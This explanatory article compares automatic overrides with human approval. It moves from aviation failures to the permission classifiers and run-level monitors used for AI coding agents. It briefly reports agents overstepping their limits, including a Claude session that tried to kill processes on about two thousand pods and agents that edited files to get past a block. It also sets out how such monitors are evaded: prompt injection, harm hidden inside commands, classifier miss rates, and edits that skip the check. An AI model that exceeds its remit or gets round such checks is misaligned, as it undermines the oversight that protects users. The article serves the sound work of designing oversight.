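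MCAS did not meet the condition of independent sensing. One faulty sensor was enough to activate it, although a second sensor on the same aircraft could have exposed the fault. Auto GCAS must not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, but MCAS had no effective check of this kind. MCAS also kept overriding pilots who were correctly resisting it. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, stays off if they disagree, and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

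Boeing had expected pilots to recognise and counter a false MCAS activation within seconds. In the accidents, they had to do this amid several other alarms, and the Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that aviation authorities later asked two industry committees to improve how safety assessments deal with pilots' reactions. A human override is a weak safeguard if its designers have only assumed that people can use it in time.

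More sensors help, but Qantas Flight 72 shows they are not always enough. In October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending brief spikes of false data, including very high angles of attack. The flight computers received data from all three units and rejected spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, the false value could get through.

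The aircraft's computers pushed its nose down twice in under three minutes, each time in response to a dangerously high angle of attack that did not exist. Australian investigators found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The A330 had independent measurements, but the software rule for combining them let a single faulty unit cause a dive, so independent sensing was again the condition that failed. Airbus had not tested the rule against spikes with that timing, and later changed the rule. Investigators knew of no other dive with this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and similar A340s, so an ordinary test programme would have been very unlikely to find the problem by chance.

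### Five conditions for an override

Auto GCAS and these two failures suggest that an automatic override needs to meet five conditions:

1. The hazard is measurable. An aircraft can calculate its height above the ground many times a second, while many of the harms an AI agent could cause have no comparable measurement.

2. The boundary is known. Engineers must be able to define what the system has to avoid and how late a recovery can begin. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters focus mainly on physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They generally do not check whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission.

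3. The backup action is reliable. It must work from the switching point, including when the system is damaged in ways the designers consider likely. It should also do as little harm as possible if it starts by mistake. Pushing the nose down helps an aircraft that is about to stall, but can destroy one that is climbing normally after take-off.

4. The sensing is independent. No single faulty sensor should be able to trigger the override, and engineers need to test what the software does when sensors disagree.

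5. False alarms are rare compared with real emergencies. By 2022, Auto GCAS had saved 12 F-16s in about eight years, or roughly three every two years, in a fleet of more than 600 equipped aircraft. If each aircraft had made just one false fly-up every ten years, there would have been about 60 a year across the fleet, or 40 for every aircraft saved.

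## Calculating whether a person or a machine should respond

Whether 40 false fly-ups for every aircraft saved would be too many depends on how much harm a false fly-up does compared with a crash. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a test for such choices. It calculates the expected loss, meaning the average loss over many occasions, from using a person and from using a machine, and gives the job to whichever has the lower expected loss.

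The test resembles signal detection theory, which *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes as a way to evaluate people, machines or the two together. Stopping a real failure is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting it continue is a correct rejection.

### Weighing misses against false stops

A simple version of the test counts only the cost of mistakes. Each responder's expected cost per action is

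p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FA,

where p is the chance that the action is a real failure, H is the share of real failures the responder stops, F is the share of harmless actions the responder stops by mistake, M is the cost of a miss, and A is the cost of a false stop.

With m for the machine and h for the person (human), the machine is cheaper if

p(1 − H<sub>m</sub>)M + (1 − p)F<sub>m</sub>A < p(1 − H<sub>h</sub>)M + (1 − p)F<sub>h</sub>A.

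Both sides contain pM, which cancels. Rearranging the rest gives

pM(H<sub>m</sub> − H<sub>h</sub>) > (1 − p)A(F<sub>m</sub> − F<sub>h</sub>).

The left side is the loss the machine avoids by catching more failures than the person, and the right side is the loss from its extra false stops. If one responder catches more failures and makes fewer false stops, that responder is the better choice for any values of p, M and A.

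The numbers in this example are invented. One in a thousand of an AI agent's actions is a real failure (p = 0.001). A false stop wastes ten minutes of someone's time, which counts as one unit of loss (A = 1). A miss causes a thousand times as much loss (M = 1,000), or about four weeks of one person's work. The machine catches 80% of failures and wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions, while the person catches 95% and wrongly stops 0.5%.

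The person's misses cost 0.001 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.05 per action, and the person's false stops add about 0.005, for a total of 0.055. The machine's total is 0.200 + 0.020 = 0.220. With no safeguard, the cost would be 1. The person here has fewer misses and fewer false stops, so no change in the cost of either error could make the machine the right choice.

### An engine failure during take-off

That comparison ignores how long each responder takes. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a case where the choice depends on time. An airliner is accelerating down the runway when an engine fails. If the plane is below a speed called V1, the pilot should abandon the take-off. At or above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. Crews know V1 beforehand, since it depends on things like the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway.

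If an engine fails just before V1, the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply the rule. In that time the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. The pilot may hesitate, because the alert may be false and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Stopping too late can send the aircraft off the end of the runway, and Inagaki notes that wrongly abandoned take-offs led to such accidents every year.

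Inagaki built a probability model of this decision and calculated the expected loss once an alert has sounded. The best choice of responder depends on the aircraft's speed:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is real.
- In between, it depends on the situation.

This result depends on the model's assumptions about how often pilots and sensors are wrong, but it explains why a fixed rule such as "the pilot always decides" can be a poor one. The pilot's judgement is just as good at the higher speed, but the pilot has less time to use it.

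Inagaki also considered helping the pilot decide faster. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out under pressure which one applies. A display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, passing authority between the pilot and the computer made decisions more accurate than better displays alone did.

### Adding the deadline to the test

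A simple way to include the deadline is to let r be the chance that the person responds in time, meaning that noticing, deciding and acting together take less than the time budget. The person then stops only rH<sub>h</sub> of real failures, and the expected cost becomes

p(1 − rH<sub>h</sub>)M + (1 − p)rF<sub>h</sub>A.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar calculation for a car whose driver has not noticed that the vehicle ahead is braking hard. They multiply the chance that the computer correctly issues a warning by the chance that the driver acts on it. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to act, so in their model it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. They do not reduce the false-alarm rate in the same way, but it makes sense to do so here, because a person who is too late to stop a harmful action is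 also too late to stop a harmless one by mistake.

Suppose the person in the example responds in time in only 10% of cases. The share of failures the person stops falls from 95% to 9.5%, and the expected cost rises from 0.055 to about 0.905. The machine's expected cost is still 0.220, so it is by far the better choice, even though the person has better judgement. The person would be the better choice only if r were above about 83%.

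The average response time is not enough to work out r. A reviewer who usually answers in 10 seconds but is away from the desk a quarter of the time might have a good median and still fall short of 83%. In the earlier database example, just understanding the alert took longer than the time budget, so r was zero.

The answer also depends on how much work a false stop loses. If stopping the agent ruins a long job, A might be much more than ten minutes. With r at 10%, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.01998A if the machine responds and 0.905 + 0.0004995A if a person does. These are equal at about A = 36, or six hours of lost work per false stop. Above that, the expected loss is lower if a person responds.

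This is still a poor result for the person, who lets through more than 90% of failures and has a cost of 0.923, not much better than having no safeguard. The test picks the better of two options even when both are bad, and it picks the person above A = 36 mainly because someone who responds too late to do anything makes very few false stops.

### Most of the machine's alarms are false

A false-alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but harmless actions are far more common than failures. In a million actions there would be 1,000 real failures, of which the machine would catch 800. It would also stop 2% of the 999,000 harmless actions, or 19,980. The share of its alarms that are real is therefore

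pH<sub>m</sub> / (pH<sub>m</sub> + (1 − p)F<sub>m</sub>) = 800 / 20,780,

which is about 4%. For half of its alarms to be real, the machine's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08%. Even the person's stops would be mostly false, with about 16% of them real when there is no deadline.

The high share of false alarms matters little if the machine acts alone and false stops do little harm. At A = 1, false alarms add only 0.02 to the average loss per action, a tenth of what the machine's misses add. The share matters a great deal if a person has to answer each alarm, because 24 in every 25 will be false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings, and that rare hazards make this worse if designers also insist on few misses. It cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, who found that a person with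 an automatic alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

### Pausing until a person decides

In a third option, the machine pauses only the actions it flags as suspicious, and a person cancels or releases each one without a deadline.

Pausing has its own cost, D, which covers the delay and the reviewer's time. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, this arrangement stops a failure only when both recognise it, which happens H<sub>m</sub>H<sub>h</sub> of the time. It wrongly cancels a harmless action only when both are wrong. The expected cost is

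p(1 − H<sub>m</sub>H<sub>h</sub>)M + (1 − p)F<sub>m</sub>F<sub>h</sub>A + qD,

where q = pH<sub>m</sub> + (1 − p)F<sub>m</sub> is the share of actions that the machine pauses. In the example, q is about 2%, or one action in 48.

Suppose each pause lasts ten minutes, most of it spent waiting for a reviewer, so D = 1. The table compares the options at different levels of loss from a false stop. It again assumes that the person responding late acts in time in 10% of cases.

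| Cost of a false stop (A) | Machine stops the action | Late person | Machine pauses, person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.905 | 0.261 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.907 | 0.261 |
| 36 | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.264 |
| 100 | 2.198 | 0.955 | 0.271 |

Pausing beats an immediate automatic stop when

(1 − p)F<sub>m</sub>(1 − F<sub>h</sub>)A > pH<sub>m</sub>(1 − H<sub>h</sub>)M + qD.

Human review is worthwhile only if releasing harmless actions saves more than is lost by waiting and by mistakenly releasing real failures. In the example, this happens once A exceeds about 3. Below that, the machine should stop the action itself, because a false stop does too little harm to justify a check. At A = 1, review would be worse than an automatic stop even if the pause did no harm, since the person wrongly releases one real failure in 20.

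Pausing beats the late person when

pH<sub>h</sub>(H<sub>m</sub> − r)M + (1 − p)F<sub>h</sub>(r − F<sub>m</sub>)A > qD.

The key term is H<sub>m</sub> − r, because a pause helps most when the machine flags failures much more often than the person would have reached them in time. With these numbers, a pause could lose more than five hours and still be better than relying on a person who responds late.

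Pausing every action for ten minutes would give a loss of 1.055, slightly worse than no safeguard. If a reviewer were always available and took only 20 seconds, the loss would be about 0.088 at A = 1, lower than for any of the three options in the table. But the reviewer wrongly cancels one harmless action in 200, so this advantage shrinks as false stops become more harmful, and above about A = 36, pausing only the actions the machine flags gives a lower loss. To beat the machine at A = 1, the reviewer would also have to keep catching at least 82% of failures while reviewing actions that each took the agent about five seconds to produce. Approval fatigue makes that doubtful over hundreds of actions.

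In other designs, the machine acts unless a person objects. One step on Sheridan's scale of automation, which Inagaki reproduces, gives a person limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a car that resists an unsafe lane change by stiffening the steering wheel, but the driver can overcome the resistance by pushing harder. Letting the driver override the car makes a false alarm less harmful, but it also lets a mistaken driver continue. For an AI agent, the designer has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the action goes ahead after a minute, the reviewer again has a deadline and may respond too late.

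### Estimating the inputs

The chance of failure, p, is often the hardest number to find. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, report that people estimate proportions fairly well unless these are close to 0 or 1. They tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as about the same. An operator should therefore count failures and divide by the number of actions, much as Mapes had to add flying hours to the fighter accident records. This works for familiar failures, such as deleting the wrong files, but there is no such count for failures nobody has anticipated.

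An exact value of p may not be necessary. If the person responds late and A = 1, the machine is the better choice unless failures are rarer than about one in 36,000. If an agent has completed n similar, independent actions without a failure, the highest plausible value of p is about 3/n, by a common rule of thumb. It would therefore take around 108,000 actions without a failure to conclude that failures are rare enough to prefer the late person, or just over six days for an agent that acts every five seconds.

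The choice between person and machine depends only on the ratio of M to A, so an owner who can't put a price on a lost database can instead estimate how many false stops would be as bad as losing it. In the example where the person is late, the machine is the better choice if that number is more than about 28.

However, these costs may depend on whether the person or the machine responds, and Sheridan and Parasuraman treat them as the same. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that braking for no reason can get a car hit from behind, while a false warning is mostly an annoyance. Using separate values of A for the person and the machine would account for the difference. An average can also look acceptable despite a small chance of a ruinous loss, and an owner who could not survive one might reasonably choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria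 other than expected value.

Independence between the machine's errors and the person's matters most for the pause, where the calculation multiplies the two error rates. If the same harmless actions fool both, the rate of false cancellations could be 0.5% instead of 0.01%. At A = 36, even the worst combination of overlapping errors would raise the expected loss from pausing only from 0.264 to about 0.45, still half that of the alternatives. An operator can check for overlap by giving both the same cases and counting how often they make the same mistake. Drills should also include bursts of alarms, because r may fall sharply when a single incident sends thousands of alerts to the same few reviewers.

 

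The weakest assumption is that each responder's error rates stay the same whatever the other one does. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students used a cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to judge for themselves when to take over. In the next seven, an alert sounded whenever the car ahead braked hard. In the eleventh trial the alert failed, and the students, who had come to rely on it, responded significantly late.

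Air traffic controllers behaved similarly in a study by Metzger and Parasuraman that Sheridan and Nadler summarise. A reliable aid helped the controllers spot conflicts between aircraft sooner. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, they noticed it late or missed it, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less than when they worked without the aid. A person's detection rate measured without the machine may therefore overstate how well they detect problems when working with it.

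False alarms can also lower the share of real failures that a reviewer catches. At A = 5 and D = 1, pausing beats an automatic stop only if the reviewer catches at least 90% of the real failures among the paused actions. A reviewer who has learned that 24 out of 25 alarms are false could easily catch less than 90%.

The machine's rates also change with its settings. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can raise fewer false alarms by waiting for more information, but this leaves a driver less time to react to a warning. Waiting therefore lowers both the machine's F and the person's r, so a designer has to redo the comparison at each setting.

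To measure a reviewer's detection rate, an operator could plant harmless test failures in ordinary work, rarely enough that reviewers don't start to expect them. At that pace, a precise estimate takes a long time. If a reviewer catches 95 of 100 planted failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%, and at A = 5 that range includes values at which the machine should stop the action without asking.

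## Automatic checks on each action compared with human approval

Makers of coding agents have already begun replacing human approval with automatic checks on each action. Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before most commands and file edits. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check called auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and has since done so for every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with a planted-failure test, in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewers in the earlier invented examples.

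### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August the figure was 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes approves 99.9% of commands.

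People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

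The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases had both problems). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

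Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Their code review would not reveal, for example, that an agent had opened a password file while working.

### One tool call in auto mode

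Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks the ones that match a pattern, and requests a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its own incident log. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool call goes through these steps in order:

1. Claude Code checks fixed permission rules. The user or employer can write rules that allow a command, deny it, or always ask the user. Auto mode sets aside any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command.
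2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. A classifier, which is a second AI model, reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. It allows or blocks each one.
4. After a block, the agent receives a reason. It can then look for a safer way to do the job or ask the user.

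The classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The user can clear many blocks by naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a branch) is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

Users can also add restrictions in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can lose a restriction if Claude Code drops the message containing it when shortening a long conversation. A fixed deny rule avoids this problem.

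Some blocks are hard denials, which the user cannot clear by giving permission. They cover actions such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. The pause limits how many times an agent can try to get around a block. If each attempt had a hypothetical 10% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be 27% after three attempts and 88% after 20. Verdicts on similar commands are not independent, so the real risk would probably grow more slowly, but limiting attempts still helps.

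When an agent runs unattended, there may be nobody to ask for approval. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. The current version refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, which is more convenient but gives a persistent agent more chances to try again.

The classifier checks each command before it runs, so it can stop damage that would otherwise spread almost at once. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example to promote its product, and one catch doesn't show how often the classifier misses harmful commands.

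### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, because a file or web page can contain instructions that an attacker has planted to take over the agent (prompt injection). If the agent follows a planted instruction and tries to send passwords to a website, the classifier can still tell that the user didn't ask for this.

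If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanations or tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. When Anthropic tried including them, the classifier became worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

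In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. A quick filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. A second stage reasoned through only the actions that the filter had flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 6.6% | 17% |
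| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and roughly tripled the misses. By the expected-loss test, if one action in a thousand is dangerous, adding the second stage is worthwhile only when a miss does less than about 780 times the harm of a false stop. False stops do little harm here because the agent usually tries another way, so for an action that could destroy a production database, the quick filter alone might be the better choice.

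The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. These rates are out of date because Anthropic has since changed the classifier's rules and its default model.

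### How Codex decides what to review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of the 720 times that human approval of each action would have required.

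The sandbox therefore accounts for most of the reduction in prompts. But a harmful action inside it, such as wrecking the project's own files, may never reach the reviewer.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also make its own read-only checks. It could find out where the job number abc123 came from, but instructions planted in a tool result could also reach it. OpenAI's testers misled it into approving commands.

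In OpenAI's evaluations, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may be requests that users shouldn't have approved, rather than false alarms. Neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's March results, which came from different cases.

Codex also interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A moving window suits long runs better than a session total. At the March false-alarm rate, Claude Code would reach 20 blocks on harmless work alone after about 5,000 tool calls, or roughly seven hours at one call every five seconds.

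Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection. All 720 attacks failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The difference mostly reflects the underlying models, because with permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against the OpenAI model. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

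### Harm hidden outside the command

Two independent tests found large gaps in auto mode's protection. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous chores, such as cancelling old computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

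Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the normal command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them. Anthropic lets these edits through because developers can review and reverse them later, but that reasoning fails if the file controls a live system. The classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. Ji and colleagues stress that their test concentrates on borderline cases, so it doesn't contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on ordinary work.

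The text of a command may not reveal what it will do. Developers often run "make clean && make" to delete temporary files and rebuild a program, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a project in which the same command deletes the source code and its history. A person reading the approval prompt would be no more likely to catch this than a classifier.

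Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container with the network off, records what changes, and gives that record to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper resembles the run-time assurance filter that simulates a command before passing it on, except that Caper observes the command's real effects.

In a test of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks when Claude Code used auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper took over the approval step. Caper blocked 2.0% of the matching harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. However, the test ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version might do better. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the container, such as an email.

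### A test with 1,053 people

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about permission prompts.

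People blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught 800 commands that people approved, and people caught 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
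| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or routine human approval could block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The people were a poor backup for the classifier. They caught about 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of 6. Presumably some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

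Requiring a person to confirm each block could have been much worse. If a command had been stopped only when both the classifier and the tester objected, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would have been stopped. A reviewer who saw only flagged commands, each with a reason, would probably do better than these testers, but would have to do far better to avoid weakening the classifier.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click approve from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

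The study probably understates how well a motivated person can review commands, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete six months of their own work.

The study also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been unusable. Anthropic's 0.4% false-block rate from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocks safe actions, but that figure comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions. Anthropic was also testing a product that it was about to make the default. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that it would still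 have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection.

People do better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

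Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so there was more reason to stay alert. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since a traveller might be happy with \$12 insurance they hadn't requested.

In another group, an AI model let routine actions through and sent doubtful ones to the participant. The model flagged all seven unwanted actions, but participants approved 46% of them, and seeing fewer prompts did not make them stricter.

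### Harm in real sessions and Apollo's retest

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

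This is more relevant than a count of blocked commands, but users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a separate test in which it spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

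The unseen attacks are the better evidence because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. After the change, the classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An operator who changes a classifier should therefore repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. The attacks were more malicious than Claude's usual mistakes, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

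Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises a timing problem that the miss rate doesn't measure. A classifier can block a risky change when the agent writes it or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early stops a lot of harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

Despite the results of its study, Anthropic advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and verifies each tool call by hand. The advice makes sense if people who choose to check a few important commands are far more careful than the testers were, but Anthropic's study did not test that.

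## Monitors and circuit breakers that watch a whole run

Checking every tool call by hand can still miss a harmful sequence. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the company's customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it finds to a working file, and emails the result through an outside service. Each step is a normal part of the job, but the email includes the raw customer data.

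A per-action check decides only whether one action is acceptable, even if it can see earlier steps, as Claude Code's classifier can. But actions that are each acceptable can add up to harm. An agent that deletes 30,000 old records may have destroyed an archive, even if each deletion was routine cleanup on its own and nobody could say which one made the total harmful. A monitor or circuit breaker can catch this kind of harm because it tracks the whole run.

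### How a monitor scores a run

The SafetyDrift monitor records three things: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only go up. After an agent reads a password, for example, the recorded data sensitivity stays at least that high. Twelve fixed rules turn these three records into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

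The monitor then works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The monitor classifies the action. Fixed rules are enough for 85% of steps, and a language model handles the rest.
3. The monitor updates the run's risk level.
4. It looks up the chance that a run at this level, on this kind of task, will reach a violation within a set number of steps.
5. If the chance is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes. Depending on what the operator has chosen, it blocks the action, adds a warning to the agent's instructions, suggests a safer alternative, or pauses until a person approves.

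In the customer-feedback example, the risk level would rise from safe to mild when the agent reads the personal details, if those count as sensitive. For communication tasks, the estimated chance of a violation within five steps of that point is 85%, so the monitor would probably intervene two steps before the email.

These chances come from a Markov chain, a model in which the next risk level depends only on the current one. Across all kinds of task, a run at mild risk had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild, and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, from which the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

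0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

Over five steps it is 46%. Real runs depend on more of their history than the simple model uses. A model that used the last three levels predicted the next one correctly 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the simple model. But when Dhodapkar and Pishori added one earlier level to the monitor, it caught no more violations.

A monitor can also use a model's internal activity. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes one that reads this activity in a small model and predicts, three steps ahead, that the agent will fail at its task. This monitor needs access to the model's internals, and it predicts task failure, which is often harmless.

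### What the SafetyDrift test measured

Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten each in communication, data handling, system administration and debugging. This produced 357 runs, which averaged about eight steps each. They used 285 runs to estimate the chances and the other 72 to test the monitor.

Of the 72 test runs, 38 ended in a violation. The monitor caught 36 of these (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. Showing it the last three actions raised those figures to 58% and 47%.

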